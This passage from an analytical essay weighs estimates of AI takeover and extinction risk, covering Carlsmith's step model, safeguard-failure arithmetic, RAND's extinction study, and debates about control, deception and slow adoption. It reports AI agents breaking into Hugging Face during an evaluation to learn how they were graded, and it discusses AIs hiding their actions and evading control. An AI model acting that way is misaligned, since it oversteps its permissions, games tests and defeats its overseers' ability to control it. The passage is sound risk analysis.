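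Even people who expect slower progress can find the risk serious. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts it above 50%. They agreed that this difference was not huge and that a plan was needed either way. If such an explosion had a 30% chance of ending in takeover, the risk from one before 2029 would be about 6% on Erdil's estimate and more than 15% on Kokotajlo's. But they would probably not both accept the 30% assumption, because they also disagreed about how well future AIs would treat people.

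### Multiplying the steps to catastrophe

Turner's estimate is a single judgment. Another method is to break the catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the probabilities. Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) to estimate how likely it is that, by 2070, AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power in ways their makers did not intend. Each probability below is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened.

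| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its strategic position | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build versions that never seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
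| Their power grows until they have permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six numbers gives 5.1%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Faster AI progress could account for a rise of about that size. If the steps about feasibility and incentives were both certain, Carlsmith's other four numbers would still give only about 10%. An estimate of one in three also requires more pessimism about alignment and about people's ability to contain a failure. For instance, a 70% chance that alignment is difficult, 80% for trillion-dollar damage and 65% for the spread to nearly all of humanity would give about 35%. People who estimate 10% and people who estimate 35% therefore disagree mostly about what happens after powerful AI arrives.

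Small changes to the individual numbers can also have a large combined effect. If each of the first five numbers in the table were ten percentage points higher, the overall probability would be 12%, and if each were ten points lower, it would be about 2%. Few people can tell just by thinking about it whether the right number for one of these steps is 40% or 50%.

Yudkowsky has a more basic objection, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. He thinks people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages and giving each one a moderate probability. His example is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to survive, gave him a 50% chance at each and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

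Yudkowsky thinks people make three mistakes when they do this. They forget to revise their beliefs after each stage. For example, a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the next one should be higher. They are also reluctant to say 97% even about steps that are almost sure to happen. And they overlook other routes to the same result that skip some of the stages.

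All three could affect Carlsmith's total. If AI systems had already evaded control and done a trillion dollars of damage, we would know that alignment had failed and that monitoring had been too weak to prevent the damage. The chance of humanity then losing control completely should perhaps be more than 40%. Carlsmith's steps also leave out other routes to catastrophe. Jurkovic, for example, worries that people will use AI to build biological weapons or will hand over too much decision-making to machines.

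However, revising the estimates at each step can also lower a probability. A trillion-dollar disaster would frighten governments into acting, which might make complete disempowerment less likely. Multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. One badly wrong estimate of Trump's chances doesn't show that forecasts of this kind are usually badly wrong. Most things that people call 2% likely don't happen, and people tend to forget those forecasts.

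The six-step format doesn't force a low total either. When Soares reviewed Carlsmith's report, he put his own probabilities on the same steps and got about 77%. A useful check is to divide the argument differently and see whether the answer changes. *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* has four premises: that people could build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100, that they will build it, that some of it will be misaligned, and that the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity. Someone who gave each premise 80% would get 41%, while someone who gave each of Carlsmith's six steps 80% would get 26%. The two arguments cover different periods and are not quite the same, but if a person's answer falls mainly because there are more steps, they are choosing probabilities out of habit rather than judging each step.

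### Multiplying the failures of each safeguard

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) start from survival in *AI Survival Stories*. They reason that AI will destroy humanity only if it becomes extremely powerful and then does so, which leaves four ways for humanity to survive:

- A scientific barrier stops AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
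- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail. If they fail independently and each has a 50% chance of failing, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. If each has a 90% chance of failing, the risk is about 66%.

This arithmetic helps explain why people in the middle of the range find both extremes implausible. An overall risk between 10% and 50% corresponds to safeguards that each fail between 56% and 84% of the time. For the overall risk to be below 1%, each would have to fail less than about 32% of the time, or one of them would have to be very reliable. For it to reach 99%, each would have to fail about 99.7% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty requires slightly less, because they assume that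 people build superintelligence, which means that the scientific barrier and the ban have already failed. Alignment and detection would still each have to fail about 99.5% of the time.

The weak point is the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. A company in a hurry may skimp on both alignment and monitoring, and a government that wants to win a race will neither ban research nor inspect it carefully. Suppose the world is equally likely to be cautious, with each safeguard having a 10% chance of failing, or reckless, with each having a 90% chance. Each safeguard then fails half the time on average, and multiplying those averages gives a 6% risk of catastrophe. The correct answer is about 33%, the average of a 66% risk in the reckless world and a nearly zero risk in the cautious one.

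The remedy is to estimate how likely each safeguard is to fail given that the earlier ones have failed. In this example, the first safeguard has a 50% chance of failing. If it fails, we probably live in the reckless world, so the second has an 82% chance of failing. The third and fourth each have a chance close to 90%. Multiplying the four chances gives 33%, the correct figure. Yudkowsky asks for the same correction in Carlsmith's method, but it is hard to apply because nobody has watched such safeguards fail before.

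The failure of one safeguard can also strengthen others. If an AI system tried to seize power and people shut it down in time, the public might demand a ban it previously thought unnecessary. There could also be more safeguards. For example, powerful AIs with different goals might hold one another in check, and a fifth safeguard with a 50% chance of failing would cut the risk from 6% to 3%.

Starting from survival doesn't escape the multiple-stage fallacy, because each extra safeguard lowers the estimated risk, just as each extra step does in Carlsmith's calculation. One could instead list the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If there were five, each with an 80% chance, the chance of survival would be 33% and the chance of catastrophe 67%. Anyone using these methods should calculate from both sides and, if the answers are far apart, should not trust either one very much.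 The calculations are more useful for finding where people disagree than for settling who is right.

### How far the outcome depends on policy

Turner said of his one-in-three estimate, "It depends on what we do next." Jurkovic put the odds at about even, on the explicit assumption that nobody slows AI down much. Both figures are partly forecasts of what people will decide, so if a warning changed those decisions, catastrophe could be avoided without the original estimate having been mistaken.

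The four safeguards allow a rough estimate of how much a policy could reduce the risk. If each has a 90% chance of failing, the risk is 66%. If governments raised a ban's chance of working to 50%, the risk would fall by nearly half, to about 36%, which is still high. A ban that lasted a few years might reduce the risk further by giving researchers time to improve alignment and detection, or it might reduce it less if it merely moved the research to countries and laboratories that were harder to watch.

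Christiano thinks policy matters a great deal but would not be enough to make people comfortable. Even if governments sharply slow AI development, he told his audience in Toronto, "the risk remains exceptionally high". He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms for now, mainly because they can't keep the results secret. According to Constantin, Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained enough access to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems to take most of the companies' algorithmic work.

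Christiano argues that poor security now could make it impossible to slow down later. Suppose a company builds a very powerful system, sees signs that it is misaligned and decides to wait. If an adversary has stolen the model or the methods behind it, the adversary can continue development, and the company will feel pressure to do the same. Christiano thinks fixing the security would take months, possibly six to twelve. That could use up most of the year for which he gives a 10% risk of takeover, so he wants the companies to stop before they see signs of misalignment. He admits that few people share this view, but thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

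Turner proposes a narrower slowdown of only the largest training runs at the leading companies, while smaller laboratories and businesses carry on. Jurkovic wants strict international rules. All three proposals are milder than MIRI's treaty, partly because the two sides see the problem differently. If alignment is nearly certain to fail, the only safe policy is to stop until researchers understand AI much better, but if it might succeed with another year or two of work, a shorter delay could help a great deal.

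Wilkins asks why somebody who believes AI could wipe out humanity would sit on OpenAI's board instead of "ripping the wires out of the walls". This is a stronger objection to someone who thinks disaster is certain than to someone who thinks it depends on what the companies do. According to 凤凰网, Christiano said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's current safety practices, and that he hoped all leading laboratories would strengthen their oversight.

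People who think the risk is avoidable also have to decide how much risk to accept for the benefits of AI. In an earlier post, *Mourning a life without AI*, Jurkovic imagined a button with a 60% chance of killing him and a 15% chance of sending him to a utopia for billions of years. He would be very scared to press it, even though the expected value is extremely positive. Someone could share his fear about AI and still want to build superintelligence eventually, since waiting might improve the odds.

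Not knowing how much time is left makes a delay harder to plan. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers it a realistic possibility, though unlikely, that humanity will lose control of its future during 2027. He warns against plans that assume superintelligence will arrive that year or that it won't. A company that spent everything on a 2027 emergency might have nothing left for 2030, while one that scheduled its main safety work for 2030 might never get to do it.

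## The case that extinction is very unlikely

Steven Pinker, a psychologist who has doubted claims of AI doom for years, finds odds like Turner's hard to believe. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) responds to the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity between one in five and one in three. Pinker remarks that this makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. He also quotes "AI 2027", a scenario Alexander co-wrote for the AI Futures Project. In one of its endings, an AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories, kills almost everyone with engineered diseases, and sends drones after the survivors.

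The comparison with Rubio makes the number vivid but doesn't show that it is too high. To show that, a sceptic needs a reason to think such a scenario would fail. The most concrete reason is that the last few thousand people would be hard to kill.

### Killing everyone is hard

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* with an engineer and a mathematician in May 2025. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tested this by trying to describe one. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

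They examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the planet. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, because people are too numerous and live in too many places.

Vermeer and his colleagues were less sure about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, a disease would have to kill 99.99995%. The researchers thought engineered diseases might approach that rate, but some communities would cut themselves off, and the AI would have to reach them in some other way. They could not tell whether this was a likely route to extinction, and they did not rule it out.

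The RAND researchers found heating the planet the hardest threat to rule out. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, since people could move towards the poles, but industry can make greenhouse gases far stronger than carbon dioxide. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their verdict that this was "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they added that it was unclear what part an AI would play. Vermeer thinks that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but that it is "not absurd" to say AI could do it.

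According to the study, an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating once there were no people to maintain it

The need for maintenance protects people for now, because an AI that killed the workers who run power stations and data centres would soon stop running too. If each of the four requirements had an independent one in ten chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be one in ten thousand. But the requirements overlap, which makes meeting all four more likely than that calculation suggests. An AI that could run power stations and factories by itself would already control many physical systems, and it would probably have persuaded people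 to give it that control. The fictional AI in "AI 2027" meets every requirement before it attacks. RAND's analysis doesn't explain why an AI would never get that far, so anyone who finds the story ridiculous needs to provide another reason.

The requirement of intent matters more. Only a hostile AI would search for survivors, and Vermeer and his colleagues consider extinction implausible unless someone is trying to cause it. They acknowledge that a capable adversary might combine several methods, so that each would need to kill fewer people. MIRI's account does not require intent to cause extinction, because MIRI expects machinery built for some other purpose to make the Earth uninhabitable. Humans have unintentionally exterminated many species, mostly by taking over their habitats. RAND examined weapons that an AI might use against people, so its findings are of little use in judging whether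 expanding industry could wipe them out unintentionally.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that an AI would not have to kill everyone in one campaign. It argues that conquerors seldom win by killing the whole population. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one for every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could kill the remaining people later, at its own pace and by whatever means it chose.

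The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already shown it could beat them, and they expected to live. They might have fought on if they had known that the occupiers meant to kill them all, though an AI could conceal such a plan. The example still shows that conquest takes much less killing than extermination. Extinction could also come long after conquest. If an AI took control in 2035 and the last person died in 2300, humanity would have been permanently disempowered within the coming decades, but not extinct. The difficulty of killing everyone is therefore a much better argument against extinction than against other existential catastrophes.

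Other researchers at RAND take loss of control seriously. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls for emergency plans for cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI, with potentially catastrophic results.

Vermeer recommends AI safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the strongest greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics. He opposes shutting AI development down, because he thinks people value its benefits too much to give them up for a "highly uncertain catastrophe". The study can't settle whether he is right, because how much benefit is worth giving up depends on how probable the catastrophe is, and he and his colleagues were sceptical of estimates of that probability. Their work also doesn't show that extinction is impossible. That would require proof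 that no AI will ever have the capabilities on the list, and that there is no other route to extinction that the three of them missed.

### Institutions change slowly

An AI can't misuse a chemical plant that nobody has connected it to. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think organisations will give AI control of such systems slowly and with conditions. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades. They expect getting people to change how they work to take longer than inventing new methods or building products that use them. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around the production line.

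They expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the clues it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help when the doctor hasn't yet noticed the infection. A few failures like this make hospitals careful about what they buy.

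Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that capability automatically brings power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. MIRI assumes that a sufficiently capable AI will become powerful whatever people do, so safety depends on its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI from becoming powerful. They would give each system access only to what its task requires, monitor it, audit it, and install circuit breakers that halt it when something goes wrong.

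Narayanan and Kapoor also think that ordinary testing would catch the literal-minded AI of thought experiments, which turns the world into paperclips because somebody told it to make as many as possible. If a robot robbed a shop because it was told to fetch paperclips quickly, its owners would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This argument is convincing for an AI that misbehaves openly, but a deceptive one would behave well until it had more control. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and expect better AI to help detect it. Whether they are right depends on whether detection improves faster than deception, which we can't learn from the adoption of AI in hospitals and factories.

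*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply, argues that the most aggressive users set the pace, not the most cautious ones. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. The users who matter most to the project's forecast are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use their own products and can adopt a new model as soon as it works.

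The possibility of automated AI research is a serious problem for the argument from slow adoption. If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, they can become far more capable inside a few companies before the rest of the economy has adopted the previous version. The AI Futures Project expected this process to begin within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor thought in 2025 that automation of AI research was more likely to increase gradually than to arrive at a single moment. The project agrees that there will be no single moment, but argues that a gradual increase can still be dangerously steep.

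Very capable AI in a laboratory still has to affect the world outside it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, which would make it harder for an AI to persuade people to lift the limits on its power. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the best humans should mark the upper limit, since the best people in each generation tend to surpass those in the last. I doubt either side can settle this by argument. But even if Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is correct, their original essay has a large gap because it excludes military AI. They say military AI involves classified capabilities and needs separate treatment, which is reasonable, but armed forces are the institutions most likely to give an AI weapons.

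Kapoor and Narayanan have since changed their minds about some of this. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking, and paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model. The last point weakens their case the most. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, when no customer was using them.

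They think the incidents also support their view that AI will cause small, visible harms before large ones. The agents were bad at hiding what they had done and came nowhere near causing a catastrophe, and the public reacted fiercely. This is good evidence that society can get some warning, but weaker evidence that it always will, because any agents that hid their actions well would be missing from the known incidents.

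By November 2026 the position had moved further from the idea that AI itself would progress slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously. They still think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. In medicine, for example, AI may well discover drugs faster, but clinical trials take years, and somebody has to work out how to speed them up without making them less safe.

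They also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks with answers a computer can check and tasks that require judgment. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers regardless of how well the agents did on benchmarks. They plan to repeat the experiment as models improve. The result matters a great deal to their disagreement with the AI Futures Project. If agents began to produce good AI research, the main bottleneck inside the AI companies would be gone, although those in hospitals, courts and factories would remain.

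Kapoor and colleagues still see a need for precautions. They want resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence, to become central. This means protecting likely targets from attack, whether by a criminal using AI or by an AI acting alone. Better computer security and better screening of orders for dangerous biological material would help in both cases. These measures would also help if alignment failed, so people who expect the worst have reason to support them too.

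None of these arguments rules out catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor presented their 2025 forecast as a median outcome, without probabilities. Half of the possibilities are therefore worse than the forecast, and some might be very bad. They called catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that we don't yet know whether the true risk is zero. The AI Futures Project complains that officials could easily take that label as permission to ignore the risk. It recalls commentators in early 2020 who thought a global pandemic too speculative to worry about because it depended on unproven assumptions about how the new coronavirus would spread.

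The estimated risk depends heavily on whether the argument is correct. Suppose someone is 90% sure that institutions will hold AI back, and thinks the risk of extinction over the next few decades is 0.1% if they do and 10% if they don't. The overall risk is then about 1.1%, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. That is still low enough to call extinction very unlikely. Treating the risk as zero would require near certainty about the institutions, and Kapoor and Narayanan have just reported that they were wrong about some of them.

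### AI need not want power

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, is much more confident. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he called an AI takeover science fiction in Seoul on 12 October. He said that AI advances gradually in many fields, so a superhuman AI could not suddenly appear and rule over people. He gave no percentage there, but he categorically ruled out a sudden takeover.

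LeCun has long held that intelligence doesn't create a desire to dominate, and Boudry thinks much the same. This refutes the assumption that an intelligent machine must want to dominate, but it doesn't show that every AI will refrain from seeking power, because power is useful for almost any goal, as MIRI argues.

LeCun told Forlini that the agents that broke into Hugging Face "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and he blamed OpenAI's sandboxes (the sealed environments in which it tests its models) for being "leaky and horribly designed". But according to Kapoor and Narayanan, the agents broke in to find out how OpenAI was grading them. OpenAI had not asked them to attack another company. If they were only trying to do well on a test, that supports LeCun's view that they had no lust for power, but the break-in would still be a case of misalignment.

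LeCun calls such incidents "totally preventable", and Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known methods would have prevented the break-in. But OpenAI did not use them. LeCun himself says that many AI laboratories lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. This weakens his reassurance, because the same laboratories will have to make much more capable systems safe. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with capabilities, but only if companies and governments invest in it. They warn that security for AI agents is unsolved and that methods that work today will not be enough for later systems.

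In Seoul, LeCun said that developing AI would be safer than building jets, provided that people set proper safety standards. His claim depends heavily on that condition. Narayanan and Kapoor list aviation among the industries that once raced to the bottom on safety, until regulation held companies responsible for their carelessness. Regulators and engineers also learned from many crashes. If AI improves gradually, as LeCun expects, developers will have failures to learn from too, and his comparison is a fair reason for hope. But sudden progress could mean that AI systems are built before the standards they need are in place.

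Jets also don't look for ways around their inspectors, as an AI might. The AI Futures Project borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides security threats into Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password will stop everyone else but is useless against Mossad, so intelligence agencies check the loyalty of their own staff as well as the locks on their doors. The project thinks that controlling a superintelligence without aligning it would be like relying on the password. This comparison only applies if the AI is both extremely capable and hostile, and LeCun disputes both assumptions. Even the AI Futures Project thinks control is valuable for moderately capable systems, partly because it gives people time to find something better.

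LeCun also said in Seoul that today's AI is not clever enough to control humanity and that, apart from mathematics and software development, it mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated. Those exceptions are important because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software, so recursive self-improvement would need those skills most. LeCun does not expect the other limits to last. He wants AI that understands the physical world and can predict the results of its actions, which would let robots do things nobody had trained them to do. If researchers succeed, his argument from the limits of current models will no longer apply.

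Others object to the idea of superintelligence itself. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Libération that it was "a science-fiction term", though not an absurd one, and that the debate about it had become very harmful (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). Narayanan and Kapoor think the concept is incoherent as people usually understand it, because intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. The AI Futures Project answers with a parody that "proves" no machine could be larger than a human. It raises puzzles such as whether a very long, thin snake is larger than a person, or whether a hot air balloon has negative size if we go by weight. People can still say that a jumbo jet is bigger than its pilot, so the parody is fair. A vague concept makes forecasts harder to check, but a machine that outperforms people at most of the things that matter could still be dangerous.

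Engineering might well keep the danger small, but LeCun's certainty would require it to work everywhere. Suppose twenty developers each had an independent 99% chance of keeping their most dangerous system under control. The chance that all twenty succeeded would be only about 82%. The remaining 18% is the chance of at least one failure, not of extinction, and most failures would presumably be more like the one in July. To show that the probability of extinction is zero, LeCun would have to show that no developer's failure could ever grow beyond people's power to stop it.

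## The case that no probability can be given

LeCun is sure that AI will not wipe out humanity, and Yudkowsky is almost sure that superintelligence would. Some critics think nobody has the evidence to justify either view, or any percentage in between. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the fullest case for this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that people can give probabilities to one-off events, and they don't object to academics or companies forecasting extinction, but they do object to governments acting on the forecasts. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and that forecasters of extinction can't supply one.

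### No past cases, no theory and no track record

A forecaster could persuade a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, by calculating from an accepted theory, or by having a good forecasting record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for extinction by AI.

Insurers estimate your chance of crashing your car from the accidents of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a class always takes some judgment, but for car accidents the choice might change the answer by only 20% or so. The choice is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro, though unprecedented, could count as a failed negotiation or as a country leaving an international agreement. For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of other animals, the industrial revolution, and accidents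 that killed many people as reference classes. Most species that ever lived have died out, but no invention has killed everyone, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of class. Narayanan and Kapoor add that none of these classes shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for missing cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out from these how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact it would take to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI progresses or how people lose control of it.

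The remaining possible basis for a probability is the forecaster's record. But being good at predicting elections doesn't show skill at predicting alien landings, and Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is about as different from anything forecasters have practised on. They also imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident of seeing the first score better.

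This overstates the problem, because the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred. A test of only rare events would need far fewer questions. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happened, the 1% would look too high, since a correct forecast would produce that result less than 5% of the time. But forecasters can't be tested on 300 extinctions, and skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over.

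Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. They argue that many people become AI researchers because they already believe AI will change the world, and that in the AI safety community a high p(doom) can be a way to show commitment. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out the reasons why estimates might be too low, on the grounds that people who want to restrict others' freedom bear the burden of proof. That is a reasonable rule for governments, but it is not evidence about the risk. Estimates might be too low, for example, because people who make their living from AI have a motive to think it is safe.

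Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares AI experts to cardiologists who look at the same scans, with one putting a patient's chance of heart failure at 0.1% and another at 99%. The patient should distrust the group, though one of the doctors might be right.

*Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* argues that more evidence may not bring such people closer to agreement about AI, as it normally would. By Bayes' rule, you update the odds of one theory against its rival by multiplying them by how much more likely the new evidence is on that theory than on the rival. Suppose one person gives doom a 1% chance and another gives it 90%. If the doom theory and the safety theory predict equally strongly that AI will improve for another year and nobody will die, the multiplier is 1, so after such a year the two people will still be at 1% and 90%.

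One commenter replied that the inhabitants of a planet never hit by a meteor could still work out what a moon-sized one would do to them. The author answered that the inhabitants would know the physics, whereas people disagree about the mechanism itself in the case of AI. This is a good answer, but the two theories do predict some different events. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, made Kapoor and Narayanan less confident in AI companies' precautions. Such evidence can narrow a disagreement even if it never yields a precise figure.

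### What people use the numbers for

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". When a famous researcher states one, she argues, the public has to trust the researcher's reputation because there is no method to examine. Averaging many experts' hunches doesn't help, in her view, because the average has no more basis than the hunches. Her own article shows how easily such a figure can be misreported. It gives Hubinger's estimate, which covered the next decade, as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030.

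She also worries that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The AI Incident Database lists more than 1,600 incidents, including a fraud in which scammers used deepfakes of the Canadian prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. Such cases are a good reason to pay attention to fraud, but they have no bearing on how likely extinction is.

In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist Tim Harford asks what the forecasts are for. He observes that people make predictions as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation, and sometimes for stranger reasons. For example, Louis XI of France planned to execute his astrologer because his prediction of a lady's death had been too accurate, but first asked him to predict his own death. The astrologer saved himself by saying that he would die three days before the king.

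In Harford's best example of a sincere forecast, a large maker of mainframe computers carefully predicted the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to what kind of machine would supply it. The forecast may have been perfectly accurate, but the company could not tell from it that laptops and game consoles were coming. Similarly, a government that knew the risk from AI was exactly 10% would not know whether to expect an engineered virus or a slow handover of decisions to machines, which call for different defences.

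Officials may also not know how to interpret a percentage. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Although they distrust such numbers, they used hers to clarify what the label means, saying it was about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist. That would put the limit at roughly 0.015%.

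Scott Alexander makes a similar point in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. People are "very unlikely" to reach Pluto by 2050 and also "very unlikely" to reach the Andromeda galaxy, but only the second would require new laws of physics. Gold wants AI researchers to explain the dangers without attaching numbers. That would avoid false precision, but it would leave the public with words as vague as Coxon's "could".

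Alexander goes too far when he says that someone with no knowledge should put the chance that AI destroys the world at 50%. By the same reasoning, that person should give 50% each to a virus and a nuclear war destroying it first, which brings the total to 150%. He does say that nobody is in this position, since we know, for example, that most technologies don't destroy the world.

Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom) too, although he is close to certain of disaster. According to *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Two people who both put the risk at 20% might answer "better laboratory security" and "a worldwide halt", which would show that they have different ideas about where the danger comes from.

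### Better and worse ways to reach a number

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard. About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument. The review informally rated each method on four criteria, and its main ratings were as follows.

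| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Structured questioning of experts | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
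| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Simple extrapolation from past events | Low | Low | High | Low |

The methods with the best ratings are also the hardest to use. Climate scientists and epidemiologists have large models that researchers can adapt to extreme cases, but nobody has one for AI takeover. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes in which the probability of each event depends on the events leading to it. It can therefore account for safeguards that tend to fail together, but when evidence is scarce, its results depend heavily on the initial probabilities its makers choose.

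Beard and colleagues recommend structured questioning of experts, particularly for AI. In the Delphi technique, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Experts with extreme views have to defend them.

Careful questioning can bring specialists closer to agreement and draw out the reasons for their views. When the researcher David Manheim asked specialists about a natural disease that would kill a billion people, many disputed that this could ever happen. He asked them for a fundamental reason why not, and then what such a disease would have to be like, and most came to a reasonable degree of agreement. One still called it impossible, but now gave a reason other people can examine, which was that public health measures would always stop it.

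Estimates can vary widely even when the method is clear. Two sets of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk that influenza experiments would start a pandemic, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million because they used different inputs. Beard and colleagues still think researchers should keep producing estimates, since societies have to decide which dangers to spend money on.

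### Deciding without a precise number

Spending decisions imply a view of the risk even when nobody states one. The American judge Richard Posner put the cost of a biological attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion. According to Reason, he calculated that the $2 billion the government was spending each year to prevent such an attack implied a yearly probability of 1 in 500,000. The calculation assumes that the money would remove the whole risk. If it removed only a tenth, the same budget would imply 1 in 50,000. Officials may never have thought about either figure, but when they set a budget they act as if the danger justified spending that much and no more.

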